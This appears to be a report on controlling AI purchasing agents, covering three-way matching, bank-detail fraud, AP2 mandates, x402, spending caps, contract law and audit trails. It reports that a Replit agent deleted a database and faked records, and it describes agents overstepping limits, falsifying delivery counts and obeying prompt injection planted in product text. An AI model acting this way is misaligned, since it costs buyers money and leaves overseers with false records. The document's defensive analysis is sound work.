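Once a deal is in place, an agent might pay a deposit, pay early to get a discount, switch suppliers, move cash between the company's accounts, or buy foreign currency to cover an invoice.

Software that looks for savings may pay invoices early to get a discount. Suppose the roller supplier takes 2% off a $12,000 invoice if the company pays in 10 days instead of 30. The company saves $240 by paying 20 days sooner, a return of about 37% a year. But if the rollers haven't arrived by day 10, the company risks paying for goods it never receives, and it loses money on average if more than 2% of such orders never arrive. Switching suppliers after paying a deposit can also waste money. If the agent has already paid a non-refundable 30% deposit on the $12,000 order, the second supplier has to be at least $3,600 cheaper to make up for it.

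Software already pays routine invoices and negotiates payment dates on its own, as the PYMNTS and Pactum examples showed. The evidence on prepayments and supplier changes comes mainly from simulations and hypothetical cases.

There is also little public evidence that companies let agents buy currency or move cash between accounts unsupervised. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead makes a bet with borrowed money and loses everything. A company could prevent this by giving the agent an account that doesn't allow borrowing and limits currency purchases to the amount of an approved invoice. For internal transfers, it could list the permitted accounts and set a minimum balance for each, so that the agent can't empty the payroll account the day before wages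 are due.

### Matching the order, delivery and invoice

Before paying, companies usually compare the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the supplier's invoice. Accountants call this a three-way match. For an order of 20 rollers at $600 each, it works like this:

| What goes wrong | Order | Delivery record | Invoice | Does the match catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sends too few | 20 at $600 | 15 | 20 at $600 | Yes |
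| Supplier raises the price | 20 at $600 | 20 | 20 at $660 | Yes |
| Plant needed only 10 | 20 at $600 | 20 | 20 at $600 | No |
| Invoice shows a criminal's bank account | 20 at $600 | 20 | 20 at $600 | No |

The match catches the first two errors because the records come from different people. If one agent controls all three records, the match can miss those errors too. Suppose the supplier emails that it has delivered 20 rollers, but the crate contains 15. An agent that fills in the delivery record from the email will enter 20, find that the records agree and pay for five missing rollers. An agent whose job is to clear mismatches might also change a correct "15" to "20", because that clears the mismatch just as calling the supplier would.

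A company's existing checks may miss this problem. ankitnanda points out in *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* that purchasing systems can flag an employee who holds conflicting permissions, but an agent often works through a service account that nobody reviews in the same way. The post draws on ankitnanda's experience advising companies and offers no data. It also describes how a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 and then generated 4,000 fake records. An agent that can write delivery records could fabricate those too.

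The remedy is separation of duties. The agent that places orders shouldn't be able to record deliveries, approve invoices or release payments. For goods, this adds little work because warehouse staff already count them. Services are harder because there is nothing to count, so the engineer who requested a repair should confirm that it happened. A second agent can take over some of these jobs, but it needs its own account and permissions.

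### Verifying changed bank details

In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and asks a customer to send future payments to a new account. A purchasing agent that updates supplier records from emails and PDFs could make the change without anyone seeing it. The real supplier may not complain until its invoices are overdue. If it bills $12,000 a week and takes four weeks to notice, the customer loses $48,000.

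The agent that reads supplier documents should therefore have no permission to change bank details. An employee should call the supplier to confirm the change, using a number the company had on file before the request arrived, since a criminal can put their own number in the request. The system should hold payments to the new account until a second employee approves the change. If 100 suppliers change accounts each year and each check takes half an hour of staff time at $80 an hour, the checks cost $4,000 a year, a third of the average misdirected payment.

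Sending a small test payment is a weaker check. It shows that the account exists, but not that it belongs to the supplier.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records an agent's authority in mandates. Each mandate has a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Others can use the signature to check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

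AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, meaning it approves one particular purchase. If a manager wants an agent to buy rollers without further approval, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The manager signs open mandates for 20 rollers from either of two suppliers, costing up to $12,000 in total. The mandates name the agent's key, so other software can't use them.
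2. The agent chooses a supplier, which sends a signed record of the sale at $11,400.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that sale. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the supplier's record. If anyone changes the record, the hash no longer matches.
4. The company's payment provider checks the amount and payee against the manager's limits, then releases a payment credential for that sale.
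5. The supplier checks the goods against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the sale. Both sides return signed receipts.

Ordinary software has to make these checks. If the agent agrees to pay $13,000, the payment provider should refuse. AP2 also has a mode in which a person approves the final purchase.

Mandates can limit payment dates, repeat purchases and the total spent under one mandate, but they don't limit the company's spending across all its mandates. If a faulty system obtains ten mandates for $50,000 each, the company can lose $500,000 even if every payment is valid.

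AP2 is still closer to a proposed standard than to normal business practice. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues tested it for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own.

### What a valid signature leaves unsettled

A signature can prove that someone approved a payment without proving that they wanted the purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none that connect the charge to the original request. AP2 can link these records, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

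The mandate can also be wrong. Aviv and colleagues showed this with a user who wanted a camera for at most $50. The seller wrote that checkout might need up to $80 of "headroom", and the agent prepared a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who could receive the money. The user trusted the explanation and signed. The seller then charged $80 for the same camera, and the payment passed every check. The attack worked only because a badly written prompt let the agent accept the seller's explanation, and the user could have noticed the higher limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software reject any limit above the one the user stated, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum.

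A seller can influence what the agent chooses even when the mandate is accurate. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) placed misleading text in product descriptions and tested agents running on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample software uses by default. In 73.3% of trials, one factual claim about a product's stock or origins led the agent to buy a more expensive item. Some version of this attack succeeded on all 17 Google models they tested. On one of two models from other companies, the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time, so developers can probably train models to resist it.

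AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It says the limits in an agent's mandate keep the worst-case effects "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly.

Louck and colleagues tested that answer by applying two of AP2's payment limits to attacks that had succeeded:

| What the seller's text achieved | Cases | Result with limits in place |
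|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to someone else | 634 | A list of approved payees blocked all of them |
| Raised the price | 534 | A limit at the requested price blocked all of them |
| Added an item within the quoted total | 597 | The price limit blocked none |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight price limit blocked all of them, but a generous one did not |

The designers' reply therefore holds for the amount and recipient of a payment, if somebody sets tight limits. AP2's sample software for purchases with a person present leaves those limits empty, presumably because the person is supposed to catch mistakes. The experiment didn't include AP2's separate limits on items and quantities, which should block an extra item if it has its own line in the order. Companies can use those limits more easily than consumers, since a requisition for rollers usually gives an exact item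 code.

Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever an agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases in one test. It also flagged all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had given no budget, but none of the eight where the user had given one. The rule doesn't help if the user clicks "confirm" without reading.

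Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, adding support for purchases without a person present and defences against the reuse of old mandates. Further work on the standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards. These criticisms apply to version 0.2, which both research teams tested. Google has accepted one problem that Louck and colleagues reported, a leak of another user's payment details, as a bug of moderate severity. When they published, an engineer was working on the leak, and their reports on misleading product claims were still under review.

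### Paying for web services with x402

Some purchases are too small and frequent for a purchase order, such as paying a few cents to look up the price of steel. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 for such payments in May 2025. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a payment works like this:

1. The agent requests the data, and the seller's server replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and where to send it.
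2. The agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation to pay.
3. An intermediary checks the signature and the agent's balance.
4. The seller prepares the data while the payment settles on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

Providing a service before payment settles is faster, but the service delivered can then fail to match the payment. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports cases in which a buyer paid and got nothing. In a live test, a single payment unlocked a service 248 times. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2, x402 and two other systems, concludes that checking each message separately is not enough, because the authorisation, payment and service have to stay consistent throughout the purchase.

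The buyer can limit its losses by keeping only a small balance in the agent's x402 wallet. An agent with $200 can't lose more than that unless other software automatically refills the wallet.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Mandates and matching check individual payments, but software can make many bad payments before anyone reacts. The US securities regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes a similar problem at the US stockbroker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The firm's trading software used no language model, but the case shows how quickly automated errors can grow and why warnings alone may not stop them.

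A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order servers and missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't formal alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software placing the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't show the limits. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

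The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not examine whether it could block erroneous orders in general. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

A company with a purchasing agent should put its payment limit in the program that releases the money, because a limit on a dashboard helps only if somebody is watching.

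### Limiting speed and total outflow

Suppose a fault causes the invented company's software to make 30 wrong payments an hour, averaging $12,000 each, during a ten-hour night:

- loss per hour: 30 × $12,000 = $360,000
- loss over the night: 10 × $360,000 = $3.6 million

A $60,000 hourly cap allows only about five of these payments an hour, which reduces the night's loss to $600,000. An alert can reduce it further, but only if it stops payments or somebody responds:

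| Controls | Loss over the night |
|---|---|
| None | $3,600,000 |
| Alert, with someone stopping payments after two hours | $720,000 |
| Hourly cap, with an alert nobody reads | $600,000 |
| Hourly cap, with someone stopping payments after two hours | $120,000 |
| Hourly cap that stops all payments until a person restarts them | $60,000 |

The automatic stop ends payments after about ten minutes. Whoever responds should find the cause before restarting payments, because Knight's technicians made the problem worse by trying a fix while the system was still trading.

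The cap also delays some legitimate payments. The company makes about 16 payments per working day, or two an hour. If they arrive at random and each is $12,000, six or more will fall in the same hour about 33 times a year. A person can handle that many interruptions. But if the company pays all its suppliers once a week, it sends about 80 payments at once, worth $960,000 in total, and the cap would spread them over 16 hours. A person should approve the weekly batch, and the hourly cap should apply to all other payments.

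The cap has to cover the whole company. If ten copies of an agent can each spend $60,000 an hour, together they can spend $600,000. The cap should also count payments when the software sends them, because hundreds more could go out before the first ones settle. Knight had neither safeguard. Its position limits ignored outstanding orders, and it had no firm-wide limit that could stop trading automatically.

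A separate limit on the number of payments helps with repeated small errors. A thousand wrong payments of $50 total only $50,000, so the hourly dollar cap would not stop them.

Neither limit catches slow fraud. One false invoice for $12,000 a week never comes near the hourly limit, but it costs $624,000 in a year, more than the capped error costs in a night. Separation of duties and bank-detail checks protect better against this kind of fraud.

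### Delaying settlement

The company can also hold approved payments until the next working day. In the example, staff would arrive to find 300 payments waiting instead of the usual handful and could cancel them before any money left. The delay rarely costs anything if suppliers allow 30 days to pay, because the software can schedule each payment a day earlier. It matters more when a discount is about to expire or a supplier won't ship an urgent part until it has the money. A person can release those payments individually after checking the recipient.

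A one-day delay doesn't remove the risk of prepaying, since the goods may take weeks to arrive. The company could put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until delivery. Lichtenberg describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies. The standard would hold an agent provider's fee in escrow until the agent completes its task. For riskier jobs, such as currency trading, the provider would also have to post collateral, and an insurer could promise to repay the user if the agent failed.

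The researchers acknowledge that insurers don't yet have good models for pricing an agent's mistakes. Escrow also depends on an accurate delivery record. If the purchasing agent can confirm the delivery itself, a false entry will release the money just as it would under the three-way match, so the warehouse should confirm the delivery.

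## Establishing who is bound by an unapproved deal and how it can be undone

A company that withholds payment for an unapproved deal may still owe the money. Suppose a plant asks for 20 conveyor rollers, but the company's software agent emails a supplier to accept an offer of 150 at $600 each. The total is $90,000, well above the agent's $50,000 limit. The ordering system would have blocked the deal, but the email bypassed it, and the supplier didn't know the agent had a limit.

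A company whose software makes an unapproved deal needs to know whether a contract exists, whether it binds the company, whether the law of mistake allows the company to undo it, and who bears any remaining loss. The answers vary by country and depend on the exact wording of the messages, so the company would need a lawyer.

### Whether a contract exists

A contract can form without human review. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. According to the Act's official comments, the intention that contract law requires comes from the programming and use of the machine.

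The drafters had simpler systems in mind, such as a carmaker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's. But they also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and they expected courts to take such programs into account when interpreting the definition. A company would therefore struggle to argue that, because nobody programmed a language model's exact words, the Act doesn't cover it.

Whether the emails amount to an offer and an acceptance still depends on ordinary contract law. If the company's earlier messages stated that only a numbered purchase order commits it, "we accept" probably didn't create a contract. It also matters whether the supplier made a firm offer. Courts often treat a price quotation as an invitation to order. In that case, the agent's email was the offer, and the company can usually withdraw it until the supplier accepts. In this example, the supplier's offer was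 firm and no message mentioned purchase orders, so a contract probably exists.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has written a similar rule for other countries to adopt. Under Article 5 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The Model Law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do.

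UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, and it is too new for a company to assume that its contracts fall under it. A company can check UNCITRAL's regular reports on which countries have enacted its model laws.

### Whether the contract binds the company

Under section 9 of the US Act, an electronic message counts as a person's own if it resulted from that person's act, which includes the acts of the person's software. The official comments give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock data falls within set parameters. That example doesn't quite settle the case of the $90,000 acceptance, which went beyond the agent's parameters, but the supplier could not see those parameters.

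The Model Law is more explicit. Under Article 7, the two sides can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result alone does not change that. The UNCITRAL guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors point to the buyer. But the article only identifies the person behind an action and leaves the legal consequences to other law.

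Courts have also been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, although another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused his refund claim and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

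The decision is a limited precedent for the $90,000 order. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information, not because the chatbot had made a contract. The tribunal handles small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and another firm, Jones Walker, notes that the decision doesn't bind US courts. Moffatt was also a consumer, and a court might expect more caution from a business that sells industrial parts. Still, the case suggests that a company is unlikely to avoid liability by calling its agent a separate entity.

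In 2026, a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, similarly held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's statements to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

A Chinese case went the other way, on quite different facts. Sixth Tone reports that a chatbot made up a university campus, insisted to a user named Liang that it was real and promised him compensation if it was wrong. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim. It held that the AI couldn't make legally binding statements of its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, neither side appealed and the judgment is final. The invented company could try the same argument, but it gave its agent an email account and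 the job of buying things, whereas the developer in Hangzhou hadn't offered its chatbot as a way to negotiate compensation.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a purchase closed by a language-model agent binds the buyer. The closest US decision of 2026 concerns computer access. Amazon had won a court order barring an agent made by the AI company Perplexity from entering its site on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court lifted the order in August, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. That reasoning fits the idea that an agent's actions belong to the person who sends it, but the ruling doesn't decide who is liable for a purchase. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that retailers can still enforce their terms of service, so a buyer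 should check whether a supplier's website bans agents.

### Whether the agent is a tool or a legal agent

If a human buyer had exceeded a secret limit, the supplier would probably rely on apparent authority. This rule binds a principal when its own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. A company that gives an employee the title "purchasing manager" can't easily escape an order by revealing an internal limit afterwards. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule also suits software.

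*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) summarises the argument of *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) by Deborah DeMott, who drafted an influential restatement of US agency law. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses it causes. Software is not a person and has no assets to pay damages with, so DeMott regards it as a tool, however independently it operates. But she thinks apparent authority could still be a basis for liability when a company presents such a tool to outsiders as able to deal on its behalf.

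Mik replies that the doctrine of apparent authority may be unnecessary, because if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does. The doctrine also requires the outsider to perceive two parties, a principal and someone acting for it, and a customer using an Amazon shopping bot probably thinks of it as Amazon. The doctrine is even harder to apply when the outsider is another company's agent, since it is unclear whose reasonable belief would count.

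The choice of theory could affect the $90,000 order. If the agent is simply a tool, the secret limit hardly matters, and the company must rely on the law of mistake. If apparent authority applies, the supplier must show that the company's conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent had authority. That is easy if the company had honoured similar orders before, but harder if the agent's 30 previous orders were all below $15,000 and a manager had signed the only large one. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects similar questions about shopping agents to depend on what the user delegated and how they set up the agent.

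Others would use more of agency law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies apparent authority directly to customer-service chatbots, so that what matters is what the business led customers to believe, not what its scripts allowed. It describes a business that refused to honour a discount code from its chatbot, cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the problem of giving an AI system incomplete instructions with implied authority, the power to do what a task reasonably requires. It also argues that computer scientists have neglected the legal duties of disclosure and loyalty. A purchasing agent might favour suppliers who pay its vendor a commission, which would be an obvious breach of loyalty if a person did it.

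Those duties are useful as design requirements, but suing an agent with no money wouldn't compensate anyone. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software architecture can address some of these concerns in ways arguably stronger than how the law disciplines human agents. A buyer is better off with a system that refuses to send an unapproved $90,000 order than with a right to sue afterwards.

Treating software as a legal agent could also hurt the company, because the law generally assumes that a principal knows what its agent knows. Suppose the supplier mentioned in the 40th email that orders over 100 rollers aren't returnable. A court could treat the company as having known this even though no employee read the email. DeMott sees an advantage in this rule, since outsiders wouldn't have to prove what happened inside an opaque system. Mik is more cautious because the rule was made for knowledge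 in human brains, and it is hard to define what it means for a language model to know something.

### Whom the error rules protect

The US Act's rule for errors mostly protects people who deal with machines. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can cancel the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. A supplier's sales clerk who typed $60 instead of $600 into the buyer's negotiating system might be able to use this rule. The buyer can't use it for the $90,000 order, because its own software made the mistake.

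The Act also protects a company that has agreed with its counterparty on a security procedure to detect errors. Under Maine's version, set out in the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the side that followed the procedure can cancel an erroneous message if the other side skipped a check that would have caught the error. The rule covers errors in messages between the parties, so it should help if the agent meant to order 15 rollers and sent "150", but it may not help if the agent deliberately accepted 150.

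The Model Law's optional Article 8 could protect a company from its own system. Under it, the supplier can't rely on the agent's action if two conditions hold:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

The supplier didn't know about the limit, and 150 rollers at the usual price isn't an absurd order, so the second condition probably fails. The first is also doubtful, because experiments have repeatedly shown language models breaking limits in their instructions, and the company's own tests may have found the same. If they did, the company will find it hard to claim that the failure was a surprise, though it shouldn't avoid testing for that reason.

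Article 8 would be much more useful if the supplier had hidden an instruction in its quotation telling the agent to order 150, because the supplier would then know that the company didn't expect the order. According to the UNCITRAL guide, the article covers interference by third parties as well as programming errors.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Effect on the $90,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| US Act, human error | A person dealing with another party's software | None, because software made the error |
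| US Act, agreed security procedure | The side that followed the procedure | None without an agreed procedure |
| Model Law, Article 8 | A company whose software acted unexpectedly | Probably none, because the supplier had no reason to suspect an error |

Where these rules don't apply, the US Act leaves the company with the ordinary law of mistake.

### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

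The leading case on mistakes in automated deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that collected prices from other exchanges. Its platform ran short of orders, and its software wrongly flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay their loans. The software automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available.

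The best price came from B2C2's software, which was set to offer Ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, when it lacked market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for Ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The law of mistake can release a party that misunderstood a contract term if the other side knew about the error. Both sides' software had closed these trades without anyone watching, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The court accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, so Quoine's mistake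 argument failed.

The majority also found that the traders had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term of the contract. The invented company has a similar problem, because its $50,000 limit was never a term of the roller contract, and its belief that the agent would respect the limit was an assumption about its own software.

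One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have reversed the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any trader would have recognised the error, he reasoned, and undoing it would have harmed nobody. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to review the results, and that a court shouldn't give them one afterwards.

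The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic. Boonen chose the fallback price, so a court could ask him why, but nobody chose 150 rollers. One company trained the language model, another built the purchasing software around it, and a buyer wrote the instructions. Perhaps none of them considered this purchase, and the agent might have made a different decision on a second run.

The majority's test could also miss obvious bad faith. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, which writes in its reasoning that the buyer probably wanted 15 rollers and that it should close the deal before anyone notices. No programmer knew about the error, so the test might find no knowledge. Mance's test would work better because it depends on how the deal would look to a reasonable person who knew the facts. As another alternative, *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts can infer an AI's intent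 without deciding whether it has a mind, since they have always inferred intent for practical purposes. The trial judge in *Quoine* also expected the law to develop for software that might have "a mind of its own".

The company would probably still be bound by the $90,000 order under either test, because the price was normal and the supplier had no sign that the quantity was wrong. The result would be different for an order of 15,000 rollers, at least under Mance's approach.

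The same law limits what a company can gain from its suppliers' mistakes. If the company instructs its agent to look for obvious pricing errors and accept them quickly, a court would have the evidence of bad intent that was missing in *Quoine*, and might undo a purchase of $600 rollers at $6 each.

### Dividing the loss by contract

If the company is bound, it bears the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. If the plant has no use for the extra 130 rollers and the supplier won't take them back, the loss is 130 × $600, or $78,000.

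The company may have a claim against the vendor of its purchasing software, especially if the vendor promised to enforce the $50,000 limit. The claim is weaker if the company gave the agent an email account that let it bypass the ordering system. The Model Law doesn't cover this relationship, so the outcome depends on the vendor's contract and local law.

Vendors usually limit what they will pay. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. This evidence is second-hand, from a personal blog, but such caps are common in software contracts. If the invented company pays $60,000 a year, the vendor would owe at most $60,000 for the $78,000 loss. If the same fault produced 20 such orders, the company would lose $1.56 million and the cap would still be $60,000.

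Other terms can reduce the vendor's payment to nothing. Vendors often make the customer responsible for its instructions, for checking the agent's output and for everything that happens through the customer's account. Many also exclude indirect losses, such as lost production when a line stops. A term requiring the customer to check every output makes little sense in a product sold to remove human review, so the customer should ask the vendor to delete it. The customer could also ask for a separate, higher liability cap for unauthorised commitments. The vendor will probably want a higher fee in return, and a small vendor may not have the money to pay a claim that large.

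Insurance may not cover the loss. A general liability policy typically covers injuries and damaged property, and a crime policy covers theft. Neither is likely to cover rollers that the company's own software agreed to buy. Some insurers have also begun to exclude losses connected with AI. Before such a purchase happens, the company should describe the $90,000 order to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of whether its policy would cover it.

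The company's best protection is a clause in its contracts with suppliers: "An order above $50,000 binds the buyer only after its purchasing manager confirms it in the supplier portal." A supplier that has signed this can't reasonably believe that the agent may close a $90,000 deal alone. The clause also serves as an agreed procedure under the Model Law and probably as a security procedure under the US Act. It reveals the agent's limit, but a supplier can learn little from a general limit of $50,000 about what the company would pay for $12,000 worth of rollers.

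Suppliers may propose a clause making the buyer responsible for every order from its account. The Model Law allows this, because the protection in Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. Someone should read the supplier's standard terms before the agent starts buying under them.

### Undoing the deal

Somebody at the company should disable the agent's ordering and email accounts as soon as they discover the deal. They should also put a hold on the order in the receiving and payment systems, since other software may otherwise accept the rollers and pay for them. Finally, they should withdraw any other offers the agent has open.

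The company should save the emails, the agent's instructions and the limit in force before anyone restarts or repairs the system. It also needs a copy of its contract with the supplier. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

**A person should call the supplier** the same day and follow up in writing. The message should identify the order, say that the company didn't intend to buy 150 rollers and isn't accepting the deal by discussing it, and ask the supplier not to cut or ship anything while they sort it out. Speed matters because the supplier may be about to buy steel for the order. Before it spends anything, it can release the company at little cost, and a judge who thinks like Mance will be more willing to help.

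A principal that wants to undo an unauthorised deal should avoid ratifying it, which happens when the principal learns about the deal and then behaves as though it had agreed. Paying a deposit, installing the extra rollers or staying silent for weeks could all ratify the deal. An automatic payment made before anyone knew about the order is easier to explain than one made a week after a manager found it. If the rollers arrive anyway, the warehouse should store them separately and tell the supplier that it is holding them for collection.

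A company that wants to cancel, correct or renegotiate an unapproved deal risks breaching the contract if it simply declares it void. Quoine did this, and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had breached its contract with B2C2. Quoine's website warned that it could cancel trades made at abnormal prices, but the court found that the warning wasn't part of the contract. A company that wants a right to cancel has to put it in the agreement.

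Rough figures show why a negotiated solution is usually better. Assume that the company keeps the 20 rollers it wanted and that the supplier earns $150 on each roller:

| Way out | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Supplier agrees to cut the order to 20 before shipping | Close to zero |
| Supplier delivers 20 a week, and the plant keeps using them | Close to zero |
| Company returns 130 for a 15% fee | $11,700 |
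| Company refuses 130 and pays the supplier's lost profit | $19,500, plus legal fees |
| Company keeps 130 rollers it can't use | $78,000 |

If the company's lawyer puts the chance of losing in court at 80% and the legal fees at $20,000, refusing the rollers has an expected cost of 0.8 × $19,500 + $20,000, or $35,600. Paying the $11,700 return fee is much cheaper. The company could also offer the supplier something other than money, such as a firm order for next quarter.

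Whatever they agree, a person with authority on each side should sign a short document that replaces the original order. The company should then correct the order in its own system, or the payment software may still try to pay for 150 rollers.

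## Keeping an audit trail and checking deals afterwards

When a human buyer's deal goes wrong, colleagues can ask the buyer what happened. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* points out that people who trade also leave messages, drafts and signed contracts behind. If an agent closed the deal alone, nobody remembers the negotiation. Asking the agent is little help, because it will compose an answer from whatever text is in its input at that moment.

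The company therefore needs an audit trail, a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision, the information behind it and the authority for it. To test the record, the company can give the file on a closed deal to an auditor who has never seen the system. Without help, the auditor should be able to establish what information the agent had, what it was allowed to do, what it offered and accepted, and which version of the software was running.

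### What to store

| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| What did the agent know? | The model's full input at each step, the supplier's original files, and every stock figure or price with its source and time |
| What did it have permission to do? | The request, the limits in force when it committed the company, and who set them |
| What did it offer and accept? | The exact text of every offer and reply, and which offer each reply answers |
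| Which software acted? | The versions of the model, instructions, harness and guardrails |
| Who or what checked the deal? | Each check's result, the exact terms it covered, and the name of any person who approved |
| What happened next? | The order, delivery record, invoice and payment, all under one request number |

The company should store the model's full input rather than a summary. Summer Yue's email agent lost an instruction when its harness shortened a long session, and only the full input from before and after the shortening would show when the instruction disappeared. The company should also store the model's output, since the same model may answer differently on a second run, and its exact version number, since a vendor may update a model without changing its name.

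Storing all this is cheap. Suppose a deal takes 40 steps and each step involves 120 kilobytes of text:

- text per deal: 40 × 120 KB = 4.8 MB
- text per year: 4,000 × 4.8 MB = 19.2 GB

That fits on a phone. Passwords and payment credentials should stay out of the log, since anyone who reads it could use them.

### One disputed order

Suppose the invented company's agent buys 20 conveyor rollers. They arrive, the company pays, and the engineer then finds that they don't fit. Her manager believes the company can return them within 30 days of delivery. The supplier says the sale was final. The record looks like this:

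| When | Event | Stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:02 | Engineer requests 20 rollers for up to $12,000 | Her message, request 4417 |
| 9:03 | Agent looks up its authority | $50,000, standard terms only, schedule version 12 |
| 9:40 | Offer A arrives: $570 each, 30-day returns | Supplier's file and its fingerprint |
| 9:41 | Terms check passes | Fingerprint of offer A |
| 10:15 | Offer B arrives: $560 each, no returns | Supplier's file and its fingerprint |
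| 10:16 | Agent submits offer B for ordering | Full input and output, software versions |
| 10:17 | Ordering system issues a $11,200 purchase order | Fingerprint of offer B, result of the 9:41 check |
| Day 9 | Warehouse counts 20 rollers | Delivery record, employee's name |
| Day 30 | Company pays $11,200 | Invoice and bank reference |

The manager remembers offer A, but the company ordered under offer B. The terms check covered only offer A, and the company's schedule of authority required a changed clause to go to a person. The fault therefore lies in the buyer's own system. The supplier did nothing wrong and may well be entitled to keep the money. The lower price saved $200, but the company has lost the whole $11,200. Under offer A, it could have returned the rollers for a 15% fee of $1,710.

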